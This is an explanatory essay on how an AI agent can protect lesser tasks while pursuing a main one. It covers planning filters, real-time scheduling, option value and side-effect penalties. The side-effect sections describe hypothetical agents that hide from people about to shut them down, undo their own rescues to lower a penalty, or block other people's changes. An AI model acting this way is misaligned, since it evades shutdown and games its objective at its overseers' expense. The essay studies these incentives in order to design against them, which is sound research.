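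Suppose the floor is 0.90 and the cap is 0.05 in the original example. Only writing the report first meets the floor, but it lowers A by 0.09, which is over the cap. If the floor then simply lapses, the agent wipes the server, although copying the logs would keep a 0.80 chance of the report and lower A by only 0.01. It would do better to fall back on ranking with slack, using the cap as the slack, which would lead it to copy the logs. In the case where copying cuts A to 0.60, wiping is the only plan within the cap, so the fallback changes nothing.

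As with slack, the cap should apply to the total loss from all the lesser tasks, measured from the start of the afternoon.

### Cheap filters and their errors

A full feasibility test requires the agent to plan for the lesser tasks from every state that might come next, which can take longer than the action itself. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a design that reduces this kind of deliberation. The agent first passes each new option through a *compatibility filter*, which removes options that conflict with plans it has already adopted, and deliberates only about the rest. A second mechanism, the *filter override*, lists the circumstances in which the agent should reconsider an existing plan. The cap on A works like an override because it sets the point at which protecting the report reduces efficiency on A enough that the agent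 should reconsider doing so.

The filter blocks less if the agent's plans leave details open. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a plan to spend all one's cash on lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan simply to buy the book, because a credit card will do. Similarly, an agent that protects the report can wipe the old server once it has a copy of the logs, unless it also protects a particular plan to read them on that server.

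Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff extended this kind of screening in 2003 to the conditions on which an agent's parallel goals depend. If one step creates a condition that a later step needs, the agent protects that condition until the later step is over. As Yao and Logan describe this line of work, each goal has a summary of the conditions that its plans will, or may, require and change. The agent uses these summaries to tell whether a new goal is certainly safe, certainly in conflict or possibly in conflict, and it postpones a goal that it can't pursue safely.

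Filters that use little compute make two kinds of mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call a filter *leaky* if it lets through incompatible options and *clogged* if it blocks compatible ones. For the server, such a filter might forbid the agent to delete any file that an unfinished task lists as an input. This filter is leaky if the report also needs a configuration file that nobody listed, and clogged if it still forbids the wipe after the agent has copied the logs.

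An agent can also deliberate too much. Bratman and colleagues imagine a robot, Rosie, who sets out to replace the picture tube of a faulty display. If she finds that someone has merely turned down the contrast, reconsidering is worthwhile. If she finds that the old tube can be repaired, she may deliberate for a long time and choose repair, which is slightly better, when she would have got more done by replacing the tube at once. No setting of the override avoids both kinds of error, because making Rosie less ready to reconsider reduces wasted deliberation but also makes her miss more worthwhile changes.

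Letting a harmful action through the filter is usually worse than blocking a harmless one, because the company could lose its logs for good, whereas a blocked action usually just wastes some time. It therefore seems sensible for the agent to run the full test before any deletion, payment or other step it can't reverse, and to rely on the quick filter for the rest. The agent should also run the full test when the hours left come close to the hours its tasks need, since it can't recover lost time.

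The time the agent spends on testing should count toward the cap. Khan and Lespérance's agent recomputes its whole set of active goals at every step, which they concede may waste resources. They suggest that a more practical agent would keep its chosen goals and reconsider them only under specific conditions, much as Bratman and colleagues had proposed.

### Duties to avoid conflict, and what subgoals imply

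The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus gave a general reason for looking ahead in this way in her 1980 article *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency*. Two obligations are consistent if there are circumstances in which both could be met, but they can still collide in practice. For example, someone may promise in good faith to be in two places on different days, then find that a cancelled train has made it impossible to keep both promises. Marcus concluded that people have a second-order duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that their obligations don't collide. In the server case, the agent can use a ranking to choose between the tasks when it has to, but under Marcus's principle it should also avoid forcing that choice needlessly.

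Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, derive a similar demand from the structure of planning. Suppose someone wants only to bake one chocolate cake. They won't care if the oven melts after the cake is done. But if they first have to go out and buy cocoa powder, they have reason not to wreck the oven or smash the eggs on the way out, because they still need both. Buying cocoa is only a means to the cake, so it comes with an implicit constraint not to make the other steps much harder.

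The constraint is broader in Wentworth and Lorell's second example, in which a chef bakes a cake to help a restaurant succeed. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so it makes sense to avoid wasting any ingredient or damaging any tool that a future dish might need, though taking this too far would mean hoarding eggs. The chef should also put the remaining eggs where the other cooks will look for them, or tell the cooks where they are. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building AI systems whose goals are all instrumental, like baking the cake, with no final goal. They hope that very many final goals would lead to roughly the same constraints. If so, a system that respected those constraints would stay out of most people's way, whatever they wanted.

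This is a good argument for a floor when the tasks serve a common purpose. The company wants both the migration and the report for the sake of its business, so an agent that wipes the logs has treated the migration as the only thing the company wants. A subgoal shouldn't make the others "much harder", but the argument doesn't settle what counts as "much", so someone still has to decide how high the floor should be.

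Max Harms raised several objections in the discussion below the essay, at first taking the proposal to be about separate agents. He argued that the chefs cooperate because they share a goal, and he saw no reason for an AI to respect people with different goals. He expected such an AI to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost anything. Wentworth answered that each subgoal is an optimisation problem with constraints. He said these constraints would rule out converting everything into batteries if that interfered with other subgoals, and that any batteries the AI did build would be easy for others to use.

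Harms then distinguished two ways to keep a subgoal from doing damage. The agent can check every action against its final goal, or it can limit itself to local, reversible changes, which are meant to be harmless whatever the goal. Checking takes a great deal of computation when the agent pursues many subgoals at once, because it has to consider combinations of actions. Limits take less computation, but Harms thought that constraints are usually "either brittle or crippling". He saw no way to write a reversibility requirement that would permit normal work without leaving loopholes for a clever optimiser. He preferred to give the agent a rough sense of how reversible its actions normally are, and have it stop and ask its principal when an action may be less reversible than that.

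The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed using prices instead of constraints. He wrote that if he were a single AI running many robots and couldn't plan all their movements together, he would set up an imaginary market with prices for iron ore, robot-hours and everything else. He would check each decision for changes that made a profit at those prices, and adjust the prices as he went. Pollution, noise and any harm he discovered later would also have prices. Another participant pointed out that such prices exist for every efficient allocation, provided that more of a good is never worse and that nobody's demand for it depends on who else has it. These are the shadow prices of the weighted rule.

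In the server example, a weight of 0.1 on the report would give the logs a value of 0.08. The agent would give up 0.01 on the migration to save them, but not 0.39, so it wouldn't need a separate cap. Weighting lesser tasks therefore limits how much the agent gives up to protect them, but it requires the company to decide how much each task matters relative to the top one, which a floor does not.

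Harms largely accepted this picture but argued that some damage is harder to quantify than to avoid. An AI whose actions provoke complicated reactions from a whole society may have no workable way to estimate the damage to its reputation. It might do better to start from a very cautious baseline and consider each departure separately. Wentworth said that he didn't particularly expect hard constraints to appear in practice and had used them mainly to illustrate the idea. The two positions are therefore fairly close. The capped floor is a similar compromise, since it is a constraint that gives way once keeping it would mean sacrificing more than a stated amount.

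### Paralysis and doomed tasks

Harms's worry about crippling constraints is justified if floors are too high. Almost every action uses some time, money or storage that another task might need. If the floor for each lesser task is its present attainable value, nearly every action fails the test. Lower floors leave room to act, but each added task reduces that room. An agent that goes down the priority list avoids a complete standstill because it stops protecting as many of the lowest-ranked tasks as it must for some action to pass. Treating inaction as the safe default does not work for tasks with deadlines.

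Bad luck can also put a task permanently below its floor. If a disk fault corrupts the logs before the agent begins, the attainable value of the report is zero whatever the agent does. An agent that applied the test literally would then discard every action, including those that would complete the migration. So the rule has to stop applying to a task that the agent can no longer keep above its floor.

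But automatic release creates a loophole. Suppose an action leaves the report with a 0.9 chance in six cases out of ten and no chance in the other four. The average is 0.54, so the action passes a floor of 0.50. In the four cases where the report has no chance, the floor is lifted and the agent can pursue the migration at full speed. A planner that looks far enough ahead may choose the action for that reason. The company can mostly close this loophole by requiring the agent to test an action's worst plausible outcome against the floor as well as its average, at least for actions that could destroy something.

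The opposite mistake is to keep making sacrifices for a task that has almost no chance of success. Under the fallback for lapsed floors, an agent with a cap of 0.05 could give up all of it to preserve a 0.02 chance of completing the report. An agent can also waste resources by carrying out its plans until one gets stuck, so Shapiro and colleagues want it to revise them earlier. Otherwise, their purchasing agent might spend $1,500 of its $1,700 on a laptop and find out only when it has to pay for the printer that it can't afford it.

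The company could therefore set a second, lower limit, perhaps 0.10, below which the agent stops making sacrifices for the report. The agent would then mark the report as inactive, as Khan and Lespérance propose, and tell the company, which might know something the agent doesn't. If somebody finds a backup of the logs at 16:00, the report becomes feasible again and the floor applies from then on.

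## What scheduling theory proves about delaying the top task

An agent that protects a lesser task still has to decide when to work on it. If the tasks compete only for time, and the agent knows each task's duration and deadline, it can calculate how long the top task can wait and still finish on time. Engineers needed such calculations for computers that run several urgent programs on one processor, for example to keep an antenna pointed at a spacecraft.

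Liu and Layland, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, proved the basic results in 1973. They study *periodic* jobs. Job $i$ makes a new request every $T_i$ units of time, and each request needs $C_i$ units of processor time. The *deadline* of a request is the moment the job's next request arrives. The *utilisation* of $m$ jobs is the share of the processor's time that they need together:

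$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{C_i}{T_i}.$$

When several jobs are waiting, the scheduler picks one to run, and it can interrupt a running job to start another. It can follow a permanent order of jobs, called *fixed priority*, or pick the job with the nearest deadline, called *earliest-deadline-first*, in which case the order keeps changing. Priority here means only which job runs first, and it need not match how important each job is to the principal.

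### Two jobs on one processor

Suppose job 1 is more important and needs 2 units of time in every 5, while job 2 needs 4 in every 7. Their total utilisation is 2/5 + 4/7, or about 0.97. Both jobs first become ready to run at time 0.

| Time | Job 1 always first | Earliest-deadline-first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Job 1 | Job 1 |
| 2 to 5 | Job 2 | Job 2 |
| 5 to 6 | Job 1, second run | Job 2, which finishes |
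| 6 to 7 | Job 1, which finishes | Job 1, second run |
| 7 to 8 | Job 2 is already late | Job 1, which finishes |

If job 1 always goes first, job 2 gets only three of its four units by its deadline at time 7. Always putting job 2 first also fails, because job 1 can't start until time 4 and finishes at 6, one unit late. Earliest-deadline-first delays the end of job 1's second run from 7 to 8, which is still before its deadline at 10. Both jobs then meet every deadline, even though they need 34 of the 35 units in each repeating cycle.

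The delay does no harm if job 1 only has to meet its deadlines, as with a migration that only has to be "done by 18:00".

### How full the processor can be

Among fixed orders, Liu and Layland show that the best one puts jobs with shorter periods first, whatever their run times. If this order misses a deadline, so does every other fixed order. It is certain to meet all deadlines if

$$U \le m\,(2^{1/m} - 1),$$

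which is about 0.83 for two jobs and 0.78 for three, and falls towards $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ as the number of jobs grows. Above the bound, the outcome depends on the periods. Two jobs can use the whole processor if the longer period is a multiple of the shorter.

Earliest-deadline-first meets every deadline exactly when $U \le 1$. If $U$ is above 1, the jobs need more time than there is, so every method fails. For the other direction, suppose the scheduler misses a deadline at time $t$. Let $L$ be the time between $t$ and the last moment before it when the processor was idle or working on something due after $t$. The processor spent all of that time on work due by $t$ and still did not finish it, so this work required more than $L$. But job $i$ contributes at most $(L/T_i)\,C_i$ to it, and all the jobs together at most $UL$. Therefore $U$ must be above 1.

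Always running one job first may only slightly reduce the time available to the others. In an example from Liu and Layland, three jobs have periods of 3, 4 and 5, and the first two each need one unit of processing time per period. The third job can have at most one unit per period under the best fixed order, and 2.08 under earliest-deadline-first. If the first job always goes first and the other two go by deadline, the third can still have 2 units, for a processor utilisation of 98.3%.

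### Stealing spare time

Lesser work often arrives unannounced and has no strict deadline. In 1992 John Lehoczky and Sandra Ramos-Thuel proposed *slack stealing*, in which the scheduler calculates how long it can postpone the urgent jobs without missing a deadline and gives that time to lesser work. *Utilizing slack time for aperiodic and sporadic requests scheduling in real-time systems*, a thesis, extends the method to schedulers with changing priorities and defines slack as this available processor time. "Spare time" is a clearer name here because "slack" in a ranking means a permitted loss on the top task.

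With earliest-deadline-first, the spare time at time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \min_{d}\,[\,d - t - W(t,d)\,],$$

where $d$ runs over all coming deadlines and $W(t,d)$ is the urgent work still to do by $d$, including requests that have yet to arrive. For the two jobs at time 0, the deadline at 5 leaves 5 − 2 = 3 units, but the deadline at 7 leaves only 7 − 2 − 4 = 1. No later deadline leaves less than 1. The scheduler can therefore run one unit of other work immediately, and both jobs will still meet all their deadlines. Looking only at job 1 would have suggested three units, and job 2 would have been late.

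Burns and Davis (2022), in *Mixed Criticality Systems*, describe another way to use spare time, with three priority bands. Lesser jobs run in the middle band. Urgent jobs start in the lowest band, and the scheduler moves each one to the highest band at the last moment that still lets it finish on time.

A migration that would end at 15:00 but is due at 18:00 has three hours to spare, so the agent can safely copy the logs first, as long as its estimate of the migration's length is right.

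### When jobs take longer than expected

Earliest-deadline-first ignores importance, so under overload it can make the most important job miss its deadline. Suppose job 1's second run turns out to need 5 units instead of 2. If job 1 always went first, it would run from 5 to 10 and finish just in time. Under earliest-deadline-first, it starts at 6, because job 2 had the nearer deadline, and finishes at 11. The one-unit delay would have done no harm if the run had taken 2 units as expected.

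A lesser job can also cause the overload. If job 2's first run needs 7 units instead of 4 and the scheduler lets late work continue, job 2 keeps the processor until time 9 because its missed deadline is still the earliest. Job 1 again finishes at 11.

Research on *mixed-criticality scheduling* addresses this problem. Burns and Davis trace it to a 2007 paper by Vestal, of Honeywell Aerospace, who noticed that a program's worst-case run time depends on how sure someone needs to be. Ordinary testing may suggest that job 1 takes at most 2 units, while a safety assessor insists on allowing for 3. Baruah later added a rule under which the scheduler plans with the shorter times. If a job exceeds its shorter time, the scheduler drops the lesser jobs and gives the vital ones up to their longer times.

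If job 1 could always take 3 units, the utilisation would be about 1.17, and no scheduler could guarantee both jobs. But in the earliest-deadline-first schedule, every run of job 1 ends at least one unit before its deadline. So if job 1 hasn't finished after 2 units, the scheduler can drop job 2 then and still give job 1 its third unit in time. Like a feasibility floor with a cap, this protects the lesser task only while doing so doesn't put the top task's deadline at risk.

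If job 1 might need 4 units, the scheduler would sometimes discover the overrun too late. The job's third run reaches 2 units at time 14, one unit before its deadline, when it might still need 2 more. Some schedulers therefore give vital jobs artificially early deadlines during normal operation, to keep more time in reserve. Burns and Davis report that, with two levels of criticality, if any method can schedule a set of jobs on a given processor, one such method can schedule them on a processor 4/3 as fast.

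Always running vital jobs first has no such guarantee. In Burns and Davis's example, a lesser job needs 1 unit by time 2, and a vital job needs $G$ units by time $G + 1$. Running the lesser job first lets both finish on time. Running the vital job first meets both deadlines only on a processor $(G+1)/2$ times as fast, which is 50 times for $G = 99$. But when the lesser job goes first, the vital job finishes exactly at its deadline, so any overrun would make it late. The lesser job should therefore go first only if the estimate for the vital one is reliable.

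Systems engineers object to dropping lesser jobs at the first overrun, since those jobs also matter and the overrun may be brief. Burns and Davis list gentler responses, such as running lesser jobs less often, shortening them, moving them to another processor, or dropping them one at a time in order of importance. Under a "bailout" scheme, a vital job that overruns gets extra time, and normal service resumes once other jobs have made up that time by skipping a run or finishing early.

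### What protecting vital tasks cost in a vehicle simulation

Zakerian (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Help?*, measured this kind of trade-off in simulations of self-driving vehicles that send computing work to nearby servers. Each of the 60 simulated cases had 200 tasks, of which 60% were vital, such as detecting obstacles, and the rest lesser, such as updating a map. The scheduler collected tasks in batches of 40, sorted each batch and assigned each task to the server that could finish it soonest.

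With earliest-deadline-first sorting alone, the servers completed 85.1% of vital tasks and 84.5% of lesser ones on time. Putting vital tasks first changed these rates to 89.6% and 73.1%. For 200 tasks, that means about five more vital tasks and nine fewer lesser ones completed on time, or 1.7 lesser tasks lost for each vital task gained. Zakerian counts a vital task as worth two lesser ones, which makes this a slight net gain. When the scheduler sorted all 200 tasks as one batch, putting vital tasks first lost 2.2 lesser tasks for each vital one gained, a net loss under the same weighting.

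Other changes helped both vital and lesser tasks. Under earliest-deadline-first, sorting 40 tasks together instead of handling them one by one raised the completion rate from 79.5% to 85.1% for vital tasks and from 80.8% to 84.5% for lesser ones. Choosing at random among the servers that could meet the deadline, instead of always taking the one that would finish soonest, raised both rates to 87.7%. A scheduler should look for such improvements before it sacrifices one task for another.

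Zakerian also added language-model agents, which adjusted the scheduler's settings once per batch while a fixed rule continued to assign the tasks, because each call to an agent took about three seconds, too long to make one for every task. The agents did not improve results under steady load. When 40 extra vital tasks with tight deadlines arrived midway, they raised the share of vital tasks completed from 75.7% to 76.3%. This gain is statistically significant but small, given that a scheduler with advance knowledge of the future could have completed about 83%.

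### A strict order for broken limits

*Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, 2026) describes a scheduler that assigns the steps of a workflow to several language models, within a budget and sometimes a deadline, and balances speed, cost and the risk of failure. If it can't meet the limits, it relaxes them by first minimising the total overshoot, weighing money and time together. It then optimises speed, cost and risk among the plans with that smallest overshoot.

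Like other strict rankings, this one can give up a lot on a lesser goal for a tiny gain on the top one. Once a workflow had run over budget, the scheduler moved many steps to a slow, free local model that could handle only one step at a time. In simulations of 80 new workflows, Mortezaagha and Rahgozar compared this scheduler with a version that instead penalized overspending by counting each overspent dollar as three. That version finished 15.2 seconds sooner on average, saving more than a tenth of the original's mean time of 130.8 seconds, and overspent by only 0.04 cents more per run.

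A scheduler that planned once and never revised its plan was faster still, by 21.2 seconds. Adding a penalty for exceeding the limit closed about 72% of that gap. So an agent that keeps recalculating can do worse than one that sticks to its plan, if each recalculation applies a rigid rule to a limit the agent has already exceeded.

### Unknown run times and missing deadlines

Liu and Layland assume that requests arrive at regular intervals and that run times are constant, two assumptions they call the "least defensible" of their five. When these don't hold, a scheduler has to plan for the longest run time and the shortest interval between requests, which can leave much of the processor idle.

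The run times of open-ended tasks are much harder to predict. When Mortezaagha and Rahgozar had real models carry out an 11-step research report, the models wrote 1.3 to 2.2 times as much as estimated, and the scheduler had to revise its plan eight times. An agent can't calculate its exact spare time from such estimates, but it can leave a margin. Suppose the migration can start at 13:00 and must finish by 18:00. It usually takes two hours, but 1% of the time it takes more than four. Based on the usual time, it can wait three hours. If the company accepts at most a 1% risk of missing the deadline, it can wait only one hour, which is still plenty of time to copy the logs.

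Burns and Davis describe the same idea for processors, where measurements of a program might show that it exceeds 55 units of time once in 100,000 runs and 70 units once in a billion. A company that moves a particular set of records only once has no such measurements, so the agent's margin will be partly a guess.

Tasks may also lack deadlines. A top task wanted "as soon as possible" has no spare time, and a lesser task without a deadline may never get done. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler for language-model agents that sorts requests by priority level and then by estimated length, without using deadlines. A steady supply of high-priority requests could keep a low-priority one waiting indefinitely. The principal can prevent this by giving each lesser task a deadline, even a generous one.

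Liu and Layland's scheduler can also interrupt a job and resume it later, but coding agents usually can't pick up where they left off. Agyemang and colleagues ran 11 of them at once, and three stopped when their connections failed, each after using about 45,000 tokens. Switching away from a half-finished task can therefore waste the work already done unless the agent saves its progress.

Finally, these models cover only competition for time. If the agent wipes the server at 13:00, a free evening won't bring back the logs.

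## What an open option is worth, and how side-effect penalties price it

Losing the logs does the company no harm if it turns out not to want the report. But an agent often has to decide how much to sacrifice for a lesser task before it knows whether the principal will still want it done. Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether to build on wild land that nobody could later restore. Their answer gives a way to work out how much keeping a task feasible is worth.

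### The price of an assigned task

Suppose the report is worth 10 to the company, costs 3 to write and succeeds with probability 0.8. A client will decide at 16:00 whether it needs the report, and the chance that it does is 0.5. If the agent commits to the report now, it spends the 3 whatever the client decides, and the expected gain is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 3 = 1.$$

If the agent waits, it spends the 3 only if the client wants the report:

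$$0.5 \times (0.8 \times 10 - 3) = 2.5.$$

If the agent wipes the server, the gain is 0, so it should accept a loss of up to 2.5 to keep the report feasible until 16:00. Copying the logs lowers the migration's chance of success by 0.01, which is worthwhile as long as the migration is worth less than 250. An agent that ignored the chance to wait would value the report at 1 and wipe the server as soon as the migration was worth more than 100.

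Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate article the same year, established the general result. If a choice is irreversible and information about its consequences will arrive later, keeping the option open has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model for a tract of land that someone can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Let $x$ be the choice in the second period, $\theta$ the information that arrives before it, and $u(x,\theta)$ the resulting benefit. The extra value, or *quasi-option value*, is

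$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_x u(x,\theta)\big] - \max_x \mathbb{E}\big[u(x,\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the value when the agent learns $\theta$ before choosing, and the second is the value when it has to choose first. The difference can't be negative, because an agent that learns $\theta$ can always ignore it. In the example it is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, because the agent saves 3 in the half of cases where the client doesn't want the report. Fisher points out that the result doesn't depend on risk aversion. Even an agent that cares only about averages should give something up to keep the option.

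Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, adds to the quasi-option value a *simple option value*, which is the worth of being able to do something later even if no news arrives. Here that is 1, for a total of 2.5. The agent should therefore give up at most 2.5 to keep the option open if it would otherwise lose the report, and at most 1.5 to wait if it would otherwise write the report immediately.

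*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that farmers could clear. If the forest turns out to be valuable, preserving it for both periods yields 320, while clearing it in the second period yields 140. If it doesn't, preserving it yields only 60, and clearing it in the second period still yields 140. Someone who waits to find out can preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, waiting is worth 230, compared with 190 for committing to preserve the forest forever.

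### When the extra value vanishes

If no new information will arrive, the quasi-option value is zero. Without the client's decision at 16:00, the agent would write the report later on the same evidence it has now, for an expected gain of 1. It should still give up as much as 1 to save the logs, but no more.

For waiting to add value, the news must also be able to change what the agent does. Suppose the client gives only a hint, which is right 80% of the time. The report is worth 0.8 × 8 − 3 = 3.4 after an encouraging hint and −1.4 after a discouraging one, so the agent drops it if the hint is discouraging. Half of the hints are encouraging, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 3.4 = 1.7. If the hint is right only 60% of the time, the report is worth 1.8 after an encouraging hint and 0.2 after a discouraging one. The agent writes it either way, so waiting adds nothing. Waiting also adds nothing if the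 agent is already certain that the client wants the report. With a definite answer instead of a hint, waiting adds the most value, 1.875, when the chance that the client wants the report is 0.375, where committing now would just break even.

The agent should also give up much less to keep an option open if its loss is easy to undo. If the company can restore the logs from a backup at a loss of 0.2, and there is a 50% chance it will have to, wiping the server carries an expected loss of only 0.1. The OECD notes that irreversibility comes in degrees, since a cleared forest may grow back as a different forest that looks much the same. Similarly, if the backup is imperfect, the agent should account for the part of the report's value that the backup can't recover.

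Waiting can also have drawbacks. If the later start lowers the report's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5, waiting is worth 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 1, the same as committing now. In the OECD's discussion of climate policy, acting now and waiting are both partly irreversible, because money spent on emission cuts is hard to recover and warming that happens in the meantime is hard to undo. An agent with a deadline likewise can't recover the hours it spends waiting.

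Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices with linear benefits. An agent can often keep part of an option, such as the last month of logs instead of the last year. Several economists later concluded that, when partial choices are possible, expecting to learn more often doesn't favour keeping more. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher dispute this in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002). They show that conditions others had treated as necessary are only sufficient, and they consider the two real exceptions they found too special to matter much in practice.

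There is little evidence on how large option values are. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the rest of the world benefits from the forest. By contrast, a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa implied that they would need compensation worth more than 75% of the project's value to go ahead immediately instead of learning for another year. For an agent, errors in the basic figures will often matter more. If the report is worth 5 instead of 10, the option's value falls from 2.5 to 0.5.

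### Relative reachability: counting the states an agent can no longer reach

The calculation so far requires a named task with a value and a probability. But next month a company may need the logs for something nobody has thought of yet. Researchers who study side effects have tried to estimate such losses without a list of tasks.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward $r$ that the agent receives for its assigned task:

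$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is a *baseline state*, $d$ measures how much worse off the agent is than in that state, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks need irreversible actions. A robot should walk around a vase on its shortest route, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette.

To compute $d$, the agent first works out how easily it could get from any state $x$ to any state $y$:

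$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,n}\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps that plan $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, $R$ is simply the probability of ever getting there. For every state $s$, the agent then subtracts its reachability from the current state from its reachability from the baseline state. It counts gains as zero and averages over all states:

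$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big).$$

Suppose the company's systems could end up in ten different states, and four of them require the logs. With $\gamma_r = 1$, wiping the server without copying the logs makes those four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.4. Copying the logs first keeps them reachable. Since skipping the copy gains 0.01 on the migration, the agent copies the logs whenever $\beta$ is above 0.025.

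A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues show that this penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because either makes a return impossible. Once the agent has to do one irreversible thing, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid others. In a box-pushing test like Sokoban, where both routes to the goal were irreversible, the agent with the simpler penalty took the shorter route and wedged the box in a corner. The agent with the relative reachability penalty pushed the box to a place where it could still be moved.

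The formula weights every state equally, so a state nobody would ever want counts as much as one in which the report exists. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights for states, which people could supply through feedback. If the weights reflected how likely the principal was to want each state and how much it would be worth, the penalty would be close to the value worked out above for the report.

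### Attainable utility: watching a sample of other goals

Comparing every pair of states is impossible outside very small worlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a set of auxiliary goals instead, each with its own reward function $R_i$. The agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the best result it could still achieve on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It compares this with the result after doing nothing, written $\varnothing$, and adds up the differences:

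$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

To make the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, the agent divides it by $\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$. It then maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}.$$

The method is called *attainable utility preservation*. Suppose the agent could score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, and 0, 0.6 and 0.7 if it wiped the server. The penalty is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.8 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.9. Dividing it by the scale of 2.0, which is the sum of the do-nothing scores, and multiplying by $\lambda = 0.67$ reduces the agent's reward for wiping the server by about 0.30.

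The gain of 0.1 on the last goal counts against the agent just as a loss would. Turner and colleagues justify penalizing gains with an example about shutdown. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any goal, so hiding from them raises its attainable value on every goal. A penalty on absolute change would therefore penalize hiding heavily, whereas one that counts only losses would not penalize it at all.

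The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the principal wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough to keep an agent from wedging a crate in a corner. They infer that the attainable values of very different goals tend to rise and fall together. Wrecking a factory's equipment, for instance, would interfere with almost any plan for the factory.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

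Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because the agent may get another task in the same environment. They add a reward for being able to do it:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^{*}(s), \qquad V_i^{*}(s) = \mathbb{E}\,\gamma^{N_i(s)}.$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task will be $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best plan for task $i$ would take from state $s$. The factor $D$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, as though the current task could end at any moment. To estimate the reward, the agent samples possible future tasks, simulates carrying out each one from its current state, and gives itself more credit the sooner it would finish.

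The sum has the same form as the first term of the quasi-option value. It averages the best result on each task, as though the agent will learn which task it has before it starts planning. An agent that had to choose one plan for all the tasks would get less. The future-task reward is therefore an option value, though it uses a crude list of tasks in which Krakovna and colleagues make every possible goal state equally likely.

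### Compared with what?

A penalty for making things worse needs a point of comparison, and each of the obvious candidates gives the agent a bad incentive.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the task began | Block other people's changes |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Undo its own success |
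| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be without the agent's latest action | Leave delayed damage in place |

In a 2018 experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, while the agent only has to reach a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for changes from its starting state takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. In the server example, such an agent might lock a folder to stop an employee from deleting old files.

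Comparison with inaction removes that incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for departing from that baseline as long as the vase stays intact. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty. Likewise, if the old server's disk were going to fail that night, an agent that had moved the records to safety could reduce its penalty by deleting them.

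Under *stepwise inaction*, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It is penalized once for rescuing the vase and then has no reason to undo the rescue. But if the agent drops a vase from a tall building, one step later the vase will break whether or not the agent does anything more. To account for such delayed damage, the agent therefore has to simulate the futures that follow from its action and from doing nothing, and compare them.

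Even stepwise inaction can fail. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that must open a door to go to the shop, where wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door. After that, the default future includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door and leaves it open. They therefore return to comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted.

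The penalty treats closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt alike, because both bring the world closer to how it would be if the agent had never acted. Telling them apart requires knowing which changes the principal wanted. The problem shrinks if the penalty covers only irreversible changes. In the vase test, relative reachability without discounting didn't penalise the rescue, so the agent had no reason to put the vase back.

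The 2020 method compares the agent with a hypothetical second agent that starts from the state inaction would have produced, and rewards a future task only when both agents have reached the goal. In a predictable world this gives $V_i^{*} = \gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, where $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of steps the two agents need to reach the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a task that takes three steps from the actual state and five from the baseline has a value of 0.59, compared with 0.73 without the second agent. A task that inaction would have made impossible has a value of zero, so the agent has no reason to save the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in predictable worlds the extra reward never gives the agent a reason to depart from the default.

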